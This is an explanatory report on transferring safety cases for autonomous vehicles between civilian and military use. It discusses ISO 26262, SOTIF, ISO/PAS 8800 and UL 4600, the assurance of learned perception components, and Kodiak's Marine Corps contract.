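# Transferring Safety Cases Between Civilian and Military Autonomous Systems

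## Safety cases, learned components and dual use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long written safety cases, and developers of automated vehicles now write them too. Armed forces have begun to buy driving software from these same developers. A company can therefore have a detailed argument that its software is safe on a Texas highway while a military customer prepares to install that software on a missile carrier. Somebody then has to decide how much of the argument still applies.

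Civilian and military customers work under different rules. Civilian engineers assess automated vehicles against technical standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function is not good enough. UL 4600 lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. For military systems, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. Military engineers also run their own safety and testing programmes.

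### What a safety case contains

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing at the consultancy Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim asserts some property of the system or of a part of it. Evidence is factual material, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. All of this holds only within a stated context, which for an automated vehicle is chiefly its operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. For a vehicle that must stop for pedestrians, a much simplified case might run to four lines:

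- Claim: the vehicle stops in time for pedestrians who cross its path.
- Argument: it will do so if it detects them at 40 metres or more and can halt within 30.
- Evidence: braking tests on a track, and detection results from staged and recorded crossings.
- Context: dry city streets, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h.

A real case has hundreds of such lines, because a top claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to settle. Engineers split it into sub-claims until they reach ones that evidence can support or refute directly. Each split needs a justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. In the example, the side claim is that only detection distance and braking distance matter, which is false if a child steps out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead.

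An objection of this sort is a defeater, a reason why a claim might not be supported. Bloomfield and colleagues, following work in informal logic, separate rebutting defeaters, which are grounds for thinking the claim false, from undercutting defeaters, which are grounds for doubting it. A test in which the car hits the dummy rebuts the claim. The discovery that every dummy was the size of an adult undercuts it, because the car may stop for children but nobody has shown that it does. Undercutting defeaters matter more when software moves to new surroundings, because the move can make old test results irrelevant but seldom makes them false.

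Companies use the term in much the same way. Kodiak AI (2026), a Californian developer of self-driving trucks, describes its safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that its driving system can operate safely in a defined environment. The company also publishes an "Autonomy Readiness Measure", the percentage of claims and evidence in its highway safety case that are materially complete. The measure was 84% in February 2026 and 93% at the end of August. *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026) reported 99% in November, with verification of the primary and backup controls among the remaining work. The measure tracks completed work, not the probability of safe operation, and the last 1% could include a claim on which much of the rest depends.

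### Why learned components are hard to assure

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by engineers. The component that recognises pedestrians in a self-driving truck is typically learned. Engineers collect many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often many millions of them, until its output matches the marks.

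The first obstacle to assurance is the lack of a complete description of what a learned component must recognise. An engineer can fully specify a brake controller by stating the deceleration required for each input, but no one has a comparable specification of "pedestrian" that covers a person pushing a bicycle, a person lying in the road and a child in a carnival costume. Developers rely on training images instead, and these have gaps that nobody has listed. This undermines a common step in safety cases, where engineers replace the claim that a component has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. As Bloomfield and colleagues point out, this substitution is justified only if the requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

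Reading the code does not help much either. The program that runs a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a reviewer can confirm that it performs them correctly without learning whether the network will detect someone in a wheelchair. That depends on the values of the network's parameters, and no established method lets a reviewer check those for correctness the way they would check a written rule.

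That leaves testing, but a learned component's errors depend on the data it receives. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 50 at night. A fleet that has 5% of its encounters with pedestrians at night will miss about one in 500 overall. With the same software, a fleet that has 80% of its encounters at night will miss about one in 60. These numbers are invented, but any measured error rate depends in the same way on the component's operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in use.

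*Dual-Use Tech Accelerates Military Autonomy Deployment*, an undated Kodiak company page, reports that Kodiak's system was driving off-road in simulation one week after the work began. The change required adapting the localiser, which works out where the truck is, to identify what to treat as a lane line on a track that has none. The company presents this as proof of adaptability, and it may be, but it also shows that the highway behaviour did not carry over without modification.

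Engineers can limit how much a safety case depends on the learned component. One of the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues surrounds the component with a safety monitor. Separate guards in the monitor check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and the monitor can trigger a recovery action. The case then depends partly on the monitor, but engineers must still argue that the guards together catch the errors that matter.

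### One driving system, two kinds of customer

Kodiak's driving system is a recent and well-documented example of dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. On 11 February 2026, Kodiak AI announced a US Marine Corps contract to integrate the system into ROGUE-Fires, an uncrewed carrier vehicle. The company intends to use its "existing software stack and hardware interfaces". The carrier is a Joint Light Tactical Vehicle fitted with a launcher for two anti-ship missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *Kodiak AI lands Marine Corps deal to add driverless tech* (2026). Another autonomy company, Forterra, had won a similar contract for the same vehicle in January 2025.

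Kodiak's civilian business is larger than its defence business, which brought in $0.5 million of the $3 million the company earned in the third quarter. By the end of September 2026, Kodiak had delivered 37 trucks to Atlas, an industrial customer, which runs them with nobody in the cab. *Kodiak and DTL Transport partner to deploy 75 autonomous trucks* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a further agreement with a carrier that hauls produce between states. Driverless long-haul service on public highways was close but had not begun as of 1 December, when Fisher (2026) discussed the coming launch with the company in *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*.

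Companies other than Kodiak have also moved software from civilian to military vehicles. Luber and Navas (2025), in *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, report that the core software behind commercial highway trucks also worked in a military pickup, and they recommend that the Pentagon make commercial autonomy software its default. Both are officers in the US reserves and openly advocate rapid adoption. Their evidence is a set of demonstrations, which show that the software can drive a military vehicle but not how safely it does so. Luber and Navas acknowledge that driving off-road in unstructured terrain remains harder than driving on roads.

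### Which rules apply to which vehicle

A self-driving vehicle bought by an army often falls outside the law of weapons. Anderson (2016), in *Challenges for the U.S. Military in Designing and Deploying Self-Driving Vehicles*, pointed out that an army truck delivering supplies is not a weapon system and so, "absent special conditions", gets no legal weapons review. Yet if the truck drives itself, it raises much the same worries about reliability and accountability as a self-driving car on a public road. (Anderson also thought that civilian developers could learn from how the Pentagon reviews weapons.) ROGUE-Fires is a harder case because its driving software moves a vehicle that carries missiles.

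A military truck that is not subject to weapons review may also be exempt from civilian vehicle law. In the United States, new motor vehicles must conform to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, but 49 CFR 571.7(c) exempts vehicles and equipment that a manufacturer builds for the US armed forces and sells to them directly, provided that they conform to the contract's specifications. The exemption was still in FindLaw's text of the federal code as of January 2025. John Womack, as acting chief counsel of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), applied it to an armoured security vehicle able to carry weapons.

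The exemption covers even school buses bought for the Army's sole use, as NHTSA told the General Services Administration in a 1990 letter. The agency called this a "narrow exception" and reasoned that when a military contract departs from a safety standard, the armed forces have presumably judged that they need the vehicle's special capabilities more than they need compliance. It still strongly recommended that the buyer write the school-bus standards into the contract, except where they conflicted with the intended use. It also noted that in 1975 it had told brake-hose makers that parts built to military specifications and sold to a military contractor could count as sold directly to the armed forces. By analogy, a driving system supplied to the builder of a military truck might also qualify, though the letter predates any such product.

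European law has a similar effect by a different route. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires manufacturers to get official approval for new road vehicles, but Article 2(2)(d) excludes vehicles designed, built or adapted "for use by the armed services only". Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act likewise excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the exclusion remains in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the new text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

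The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use software because, according to *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act, and its provider must comply. An army that uses a civilian system for defence is outside the Act for that use. Anyone who puts a military system to civilian use, even temporarily, must make sure that it complies. The Act adds little for road vehicles, because only a few of its articles apply directly to their product group. The detailed requirements have to come through vehicle-approval law, which excludes purely military vehicles.

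These exclusions remove legal duties under civilian law, but a military buyer can still require an ISO 26262 assessment or a UL 4600 safety case by contract, much as NHTSA urged the Army to do with its buses.

Even where UL 4600 or Article 36 applies, neither yields a government certificate that a vehicle is safe. Under EU type-approval, by contrast, a public authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the relevant requirements. UL 4600 is a standard from a private body. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of the outcome-based approach, which sets high-level objectives and leaves the developer to produce an argument showing how the system meets them. An Article 36 review officially decides whether using a weapon would be lawful, but a lawful weapon can still be dangerous to the soldiers who drive beside it.

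Civilian regulators are moving towards the safety-case approach. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations body adopted what The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to submit their safety processes to audits and provide structured evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

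### Transferring a method, evidence or a conclusion

The method, evidence and conclusion of a safety case can differ in whether they transfer between civilian and military use.

A method is a way of building the safety case, including how to search for hazards, split claims and look for defeaters. It transfers if it still makes sense in the new setting. There is already some sign that methods do transfer. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates for a defence laboratory, with some defence requirements in mind, and placed them in the same outcome-based tradition as UL 4600.

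Evidence is a particular result, such as a braking distance or a detection rate. It remains valid in a new setting only if certain conditions, called its assumptions of use, hold there. Braking tests assume a certain vehicle weight, which armour would change. Detection results may assume people in ordinary clothes, but a military truck will meet soldiers in camouflage. Anderson gives the example of Google's 2016 cars, which started each journey with a highly detailed map of the road. A vehicle in combat may have no such map, so results obtained with one would be a poor guide to driving without it. Kodiak says that its system treats maps as one input among several and can drive from satellite images alone. If so, results for Kodiak's trucks do not depend on a detailed map, but the other assumptions still apply.

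The conclusion is the top claim, that the system is acceptably safe. It depends on both the evidence and what the people responsible regard as acceptable. If a supply truck stops for every person in the road, exactly as it did in civilian tests, the evidence has carried over, but the conclusion may not hold where attackers can halt a convoy by standing in front of it. The conclusion can also hold when the evidence does not carry over. A truck that moves around a depot at walking pace may well be safe, although highway tests do not show it.

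Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "substitution" for an argument that turns a claim about one object into a claim about an equivalent object. Arguing that the military truck is safe because its civilian twin is safe is a substitution. This is a reasonable way to argue, but nearly all of the difficulty lies in showing that the two trucks are equivalent. Identical software is not enough to show this, as the day and night fleets illustrate.

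Kodiak's practice in its civilian business supports the same conclusion. The company uses a single AI architecture but writes a separate safety case for each operating environment. Its highway case builds on an earlier one for industrial trucks in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region. The method and some of the groundwork carry over, but Kodiak still has to show that the system is safe in the new environment. The company is less careful in its pitch to the military, where it cites more than 500,000 autonomous commercial miles and says that everything learned from them improves the system it will deliver to the Department of Defense. It adds that rough off-road driving leaves the system better prepared for highways. Both statements may be true of the software's quality, but the evidence behind them has to be assessed item by item before it can support a safety case. Runs through Texas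 desert and Michigan snow can give a freight customer substantial evidence about dust and vibration, but almost none about merging into fast traffic outside Dallas.

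## What ISO 26262 and SOTIF ask of learned components

ISO 26262 applies when a truck brakes hard on a clear road because a memory chip has failed, and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) applies when it does so because the camera software has mistaken a shadow for a person. ISO 26262 assumes that software is written by hand, and most of the difficulties in applying it to learned components follow from that assumption.

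### From a hazard to an integrity level

Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the ways a function can malfunction and combine each with the situations in which the vehicle operates. Each combination is a hazardous event, such as full braking without cause on a busy highway. The engineers then rate each event for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the vehicle is in that situation, whether or not anything malfunctions) and controllability (how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm).

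| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
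| 4 | (not used) | Over 10% of operating time | (not used) |

Together the ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The standard sets out the levels in a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. If no rating is zero, a total of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM (quality management), which means ordinary good practice is enough.

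Each hazardous event leads to a safety goal, for example that the truck must not brake hard without cause. The goal inherits the event's ASIL, as do the detailed hardware and software requirements that engineers derive from it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) sums up the reasoning as the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptably low. For software, the ASIL therefore sets how rigorously developers must work and doesn't require them to measure how often the program fails.

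In ISO 26262, rigour means using particular methods. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 of them in the software part of the standard, from coding rules to types of test, and how strongly the standard recommends each one depends on the ASIL. One method is independent parallel redundancy, where separate pieces of software do the same job so that one can cover for another. The standard makes no recommendation about it at ASIL A or B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

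### Hard braking with nobody at the wheel

Suppose a loaded truck is travelling at 90 km/h on a busy highway when a fault fully applies the brakes. A car driver who runs into the back of the trailer at speed could be killed, so severity is 3. The truck has traffic close behind it for well over a tenth of its operating time, so exposure is 4. If a driver aboard the truck can override the brakes by pressing the accelerator, and the drivers behind are reasonably alert, engineers might judge that more than 90% of such events would end without harm. Controllability is then 2, the total is 9 and the goal gets ASIL C.

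Without the driver, only the people behind can prevent the collision. If fewer than 90% of them would manage it, controllability becomes 3, the safety goal rises from ASIL C to ASIL D, and redundancy becomes highly recommended. Removing the driver accounts for the whole increase, since the brakes, the road and the fault are the same. These ratings are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones.

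Other road users can do very little about some hazards, such as a driverless truck's steering failing on a bend, so the obvious controllability rating for these is always C3. If the rating is nearly always the same, it no longer distinguishes a truck with a good backup system from one with none.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way round this. Three of its six authors work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The paper reads the standard's definition of controllability as depending on the "timely reactions of the driver", although in practice engineers count other road users' reactions too. For vehicles that need no driver, it replaces the driver's reaction with two measurable properties.

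Transferability is the vehicle's ability to pass control to a backup and reach a low-risk state, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, before a fault causes harm. Its classes run from T0, a seamless and fully redundant handover, to T3, no usable backup. Engineers would assign the class by injecting faults and recording how often the manoeuvre succeeds. They would use the lower end of the confidence interval for that rate and state the conditions. Predictability is how well people nearby can anticipate the vehicle's next move before they have to commit to their own. It is assessed on four measures: how usual the motion is, how clearly it shows what the vehicle will do next, whether the signals match the motion, and how often the vehicle moves abruptly for no visible reason. The worst of the four sets the class, from P0 to P3.

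The combined score is min(3, T + penalty), where the penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. Suppose a truck's backup can normally reach the shoulder (T1) but sometimes brakes sharply in free traffic, which puts it in P2. The truck scores 2. Where roadworks block the shoulder, the backup can only stop in the lane (T2), which raises the score to 3. Shinde and colleagues want developers to report this gap between the designed and the achievable class openly for each set of conditions.

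They present the score as supplementary evidence and rule out using it to relax an ASIL. But they also want it to inform the controllability rating, on which the ASIL depends, so it would probably lower the level in some cases. They limit this problem by not allowing a backup that has already improved the controllability rating to count again as a safety measure that meets the resulting ASIL. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has yet calibrated the thresholds against data on real hazardous events.

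### Which software methods still work

An ASIL D rating calls for the most demanding methods, but many of them make no sense for a neural network. ISO 26262's design principles for software units include limited use of pointers, no recursion and no reuse of a variable name for a second purpose. A trained network has no pointers, recursion or variable names, so these rules do not apply to it.

Salay and Czarnecki went through the software part of the 2011 edition requirement by requirement. They traced the problems to the two obstacles seen with the pedestrian detector, the lack of a full specification and the difficulty of interpreting a trained network. They then scored how much of the standard's verification (checking a design against its specification) and testing would still be usable given each obstacle. A highly recommended method counts twice as much as a recommended one. If an ASIL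 had two highly recommended methods and one recommended one, the total weight would be 5, and losing one highly recommended method would leave 3/5, or 0.60. They averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

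A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both a specification and a readable model, a combination the table leaves out. Any method that works when both are missing also works when only one is, so the combined scores can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. At least 74% of the verification methods, by weight, cannot be used, and the safety case has to rely more on testing, where at most about half of the weighted methods remain.

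Salay and Czarnecki propose 12 new requirements and amend three existing ones. One of the new requirements is a decision gate under which developers must program a safety requirement, rather than train it, if they can fully specify it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs a learned component because nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian. If the vehicle only has to avoid hitting things, "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is enough and does not need a learned component.

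For what remains, developers would write the strongest partial specification they can and set requirements for the data. A partial specification states facts that must hold for every input, including untested ones. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. Another is that moving a person to a different part of the image must not change the answer. Developers can use such facts to generate training images, check the finished network or catch errors while the vehicle is driving. But some of the facts depend on the setting. One suggested rule, that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road, is no use to a vehicle crossing open ground among infantry.

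The data requirements call for good coverage of the possible inputs, with more examples where mistakes would be more dangerous. Under other proposals, developers would choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job and check that the network passes each test for the right reason. For example, a detector passes for the wrong reason if it finds people in the test images only because they are on pavements.

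ISO 26262 accepts that hardware will fail at random at some very low rate, but it treats software faults as mistakes that developers can remove. Salay and Czarnecki infer that every failure on the test set is serious, whatever the ASIL. But learned components nearly always fail some tests, and retraining to correct one failure can introduce another. Where developers cannot get the error rate low enough, Salay and Czarnecki would add other protection, such as a second detector of a different type or a programmed rule that takes over when the network's confidence is low.

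*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that retraining a network can produce a very different internal structure, even if the network behaves much the same. An assessment of the old network's internal structure may therefore not apply to the new one. A military customer who retrains a highway detector on desert images should expect to repeat that part of the assessment. For similar reasons, the paper advises against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, leaving no separate components to assess.

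That paper instead counted 34 techniques for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to machine learning. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019) report that this analysis found 70% of the highly recommended techniques usable, directly or after adaptation. They object that it never examined how well those techniques catch the faults peculiar to machine learning. The same criticism applies to the 2018 scores, which show whether a method can be applied, not whether it helps. Radlak and colleagues also spread the machine-learning work across the whole of ISO 26262, starting with the first description of the function, whereas Salay and Czarnecki had covered only software.

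### Hazards without a fault

Under ISO 26262, a detector that misses a pedestrian because of sun glare has not malfunctioned. The standard assumes that a function is safe when it works as intended, an assumption SOTIF does not make. ISO (2022) notes in the introduction to the SOTIF standard that the problem of unsafe behavior without a malfunction is particularly relevant to machine learning.

The standard uses the term functional insufficiency for a weakness in the function itself. It may be an insufficiency of specification, such as when nobody stated how well the detector must work in glare, or a performance insufficiency, when the requirement exists but the camera and network cannot meet it. The weakness can cause harm only when a triggering condition, here a low sun directly ahead, activates it. The detector then misses someone, the vehicle fails to brake, and a collision follows if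 the person is in its path and nobody intervenes.

SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: tests show that the detector finds people at midday | Area 2: tests show that it misses people in low sun |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has tested it in light fog, where it happens to work | Area 3: it misses people in low sun, but nobody has noticed yet |

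The aim is to shrink the two hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Low sun, for example, may start in area 3. It moves to area 2 when an engineer analysing camera weaknesses, or a test driver heading west one evening, discovers the problem. Discovery alone does not make anyone safer, but it allows developers to address the problem.

The developers first need to know how much risk may remain. SOTIF calls this the acceptance criterion. One of the standard's examples is a maximum accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics. Another compares an unwanted steering correction with a gust of wind, which drivers are known to cope with. For the detector, suppose the developers settle on at most one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million km.

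The developers can then change the system, for example by adding a lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, or by collecting more training images taken facing the sun. They can also restrict the function, so that the vehicle slows down when the sun is low and ahead, or drives such routes at another time of day. The standard also allows handing control to a person, but a driverless vehicle has nobody to take over. After any of these changes, the developers test the known scenario again. If the detector now finds people reliably in low sun, the scenario moves to area 1.

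Area 3 is harder because no one can write a test for a condition they have not thought of. Developers instead drive long distances on representative routes to look for such conditions. If collisions occur at a constant average rate, 30 million km without one gives about 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million km. But if only 1% of that distance was driven in low sun, those 300,000 km are far too few to support the same claim for a fleet that always sets out at dawn. And if the developers retrain the network halfway through, the earlier distance was driven with a version that is no longer in use.

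The work continues after release, when the developer monitors the fleet for problems that testing missed. Small changes to the vehicle also matter. ISO notes that the optical properties of the windscreen can affect a camera, and that the way a sensor is mounted can expose it to vibration. An army that fits thick armoured glass in front of the camera may bring back the low-sun problem even if the software is unchanged.

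### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

SOTIF covers the weaknesses of AI algorithms but has no detailed software development rules comparable to those in ISO 26262, as Salay and Czarnecki observed of the draft they saw in 2018. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, partly fills this gap. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard. It focuses on machine learning in vehicles and describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety argument, but does not detail any one method, such as deep neural networks.

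ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside ISO 26262 and SOTIF. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) presents a case study of a learned component that estimates the charge left in a battery. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the conventional electronics and software around them. The study did not apply SOTIF because the battery function has no complex sensors. A pedestrian detector relies on such sensors, so it would need all three documents.

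For the low-sun problem, the main addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is a life cycle for datasets, with safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. Developers would ask which gaps in the images could lead to a missed pedestrian, require images taken into the sun at different solar heights and in different seasons, and check that the finished dataset meets that requirement. The document also has a chapter on assurance arguments and another on operation, which covers retraining and the new approval that a retrained model needs. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), weaknesses found in operation should feed back into the safety requirements for the AI.

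ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that existing standards do not provide this translation for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the missing step. Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one collision with a person in 10 million km, and the vehicle meets a person in its path once every 1,000 km. It then has 10,000 such encounters for each allowed collision. If a backup sensor catches 99 out of every 100 people the detector misses, the detector may miss one person in 100. At a military camp where somebody steps in front of the vehicle every kilometre, the same criterion and backup allow the detector to miss only one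 person in 100,000. The detector's target is a thousand times stricter, although neither the software nor the accepted risk has changed. If the backup is another camera that the same sun glare can blind, both of these allowed miss rates are too high.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, the problem of making a model act as people intend.

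### The next editions

The second and current edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, extended the standard to trucks and buses. ISO reviewed Part 6, which covers software, in 2024 and confirmed it unchanged, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018). Developers of learned components therefore still work with a list of methods written for programmers.

A third edition of ISO 26262 is being drafted. On 14 October 2026, national standards bodies began a 12-week ballot, running into January 2027, on the drafts of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*. The certification company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the edition would not be published before 2027, and listed artificial intelligence among the topics to be updated. The draft of Part 8 still excludes how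 well a system performs when nothing is broken, so the current division between ISO 26262 and SOTIF will probably continue.

The next edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is at an earlier stage. It was a working draft in July 2026, and the 2022 edition remains in force. ISO also marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, about a year after publishing it, and listed two preliminary follow-up projects as abandoned. A military contract that cites any of these documents should give the edition, since the requirements for AI may soon change.

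### The civilian world behind the numbers

An army could use the ISO 26262 rating scheme unchanged, because nothing in it is specific to civilian or military systems. But the values that engineers put into it describe ordinary traffic, so they may not suit military use.

Exposure shows this most clearly. The standard's guidance puts situations that most drivers encounter less than once a year in the lowest exposure class, and its examples treat snow and ice as low exposure. Very few civilians drive at night with their headlights off. If a thermal camera failed while someone was doing so, severity and controllability might both be rated 3, but exposure would be rated 1, for a total of 7, or ASIL A. A military unit that regularly drives without lights would rate exposure at 4, which gives ASIL D. A camera developed to ASIL A for the civilian market would then be three levels below what the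 unit requires, even though the original analysis was correct for civilian use.

The difference can also favour the army. If a truck crossing open desert has another vehicle close behind it less than 1% of the time, its exposure for the hard-braking hazard is 2, and the driverless case drops from ASIL D to B. A component built to that level for the army could not be used on a highway without further work.

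Controllability depends on the people involved. Civilian ratings assume typical drivers with a normal view of the road. Soldiers in a convoy may do better because they have trained to keep their distance, or worse if they are exhausted and looking through a narrow slit of armoured glass. Only tests with such drivers could settle it. The predictability measure from Shinde and colleagues makes a more basic civilian assumption, that it is good for everyone nearby to know what the vehicle will do next. That is clearly right on a public road, but an army may not want its trucks to be easy to anticipate.

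ISO 26262 rates severity only by injury to people. If a supply truck stops for no reason and hurts nobody, the severity is 0, even if a unit runs out of ammunition as a result. Developers also tend to treat a standstill as the safe state, and Shinde and colleagues rank a backup partly by whether it can get the vehicle to the shoulder. Under fire, the shoulder may be the worst place to stop. SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of the function, so an engineer can follow it fully without considering an enemy who knows how to make the truck stop.

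The acceptance criterion has the same civilian origin. A limit based on traffic statistics compares the automated vehicle with people driving on public roads, where the risk per kilometre is well documented and fairly stable. A contested supply route has no comparable average, and the risk from driving there may be much smaller than the risk from spending more time on the route.

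## The UL 4600 safety case for automated driving

UL 4600 deals with explaining why the whole vehicle is safe to drive with nobody aboard. A developer can follow both ISO 26262 and SOTIF without explaining this. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body related to the certification company UL, published the first edition in April 2020. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest in June 2026.

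UL 4600 covers the quality of the argument that a product is safe. "We're not standardizing the product," said Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who wrote the original proposal, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

### An argument in place of a list of methods

UL 4600 requires developers to argue that the remaining risk of their chosen design is acceptable, and it lists what the argument must address. It does not prescribe a particular design, whereas ISO 26262 highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for ASIL D software. Each entry in UL 4600's list is a "prompt element", which may be a hazard, a topic such as maintenance, or a pitfall in reasoning such as assuming that two sensors never fail together. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) compares the prompts to the question "Have you considered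 this?" Wagner and Carlan both work at Edge Case Research, a safety company that helped to develop the standard.

The prompts in UL 4600 come in four grades, from mandatory to recommended. The lists are deliberately incomplete, so developers must add hazards specific to their own vehicle. The standard does require a few specific pieces of work, such as a hazard log, a running record of known hazards and what the developers did about each.

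Work done under other standards can support the overall argument. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), Koopman expected most teams to use ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard, although UL 4600 requires neither. A military programme that already follows MIL-STD-882 could therefore use its existing safety work in a UL 4600 case without first converting it to a civilian format.

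UL acknowledges that UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk, so developers have to take their risk target from elsewhere. This makes the standard easy to reuse, because an army can keep the structure and substitute its own target. It also means two vehicles can both conform even if one is far more dangerous than the other.

UL (2023) covers more than highway driving. It includes situations such as a farm field used as an overflow car park, with cows and hay bales in the way, and a street where a fire has drawn a crowd. It also covers foreseeable abuse and physical attacks on sensors, whereas SOTIF excludes deliberate abuse. It requires little more than a security plan for cybersecurity.

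A larger gap for military users is human supervision. UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle drives unsupervised, and gives no guidance on how to show that a supervisor or remote driver is effective. If one soldier watches six supply trucks on a screen and can stop any of them, the army needs another source of evidence that the soldier will notice a problem in time.

### What the case has to show about a learned component

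UL 4600 has separate sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the voting draft and found that a claim of acceptable perception needs at least two figures to support it. The false negative rate measures how often the system misses real objects, and the false positive rate measures how often it reports objects that are not there. Developers need both, because a detector that reports a person everywhere misses nobody but makes the truck brake when nothing is there. The developer again has to justify which values are acceptable.

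Both rates depend on the data behind them. The argument must address the effects of biased, incorrect or incomplete data, including training data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, gives a more specific method, in which developers write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. One example of a relevance requirement for a vehicle's detector is that every image must show the view from a sensor position representative of that vehicle, which rules out aerial photographs. The same requirement could rule out images from the roof of a highway truck if the military vehicle's camera is a metre lower.

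*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies this kind of requirement in a complete safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system. It requires that each image contain at most one pedestrian. This restriction keeps the problem manageable, but the resulting evidence does not cover groups, such as a family crossing together or a column of infantry.

Good average results can also hide fragility. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) cites research in which slight haze or defocus caused perception systems to miss objects. One mathematical check, pointwise robustness, tests whether small changes to a particular image leave the network's answer unchanged. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) warns that passing this check does not show that a system is robust.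 A network could pass on every image in the test set and still fail with mud on the lens, because mud is not a small change to any of those images.

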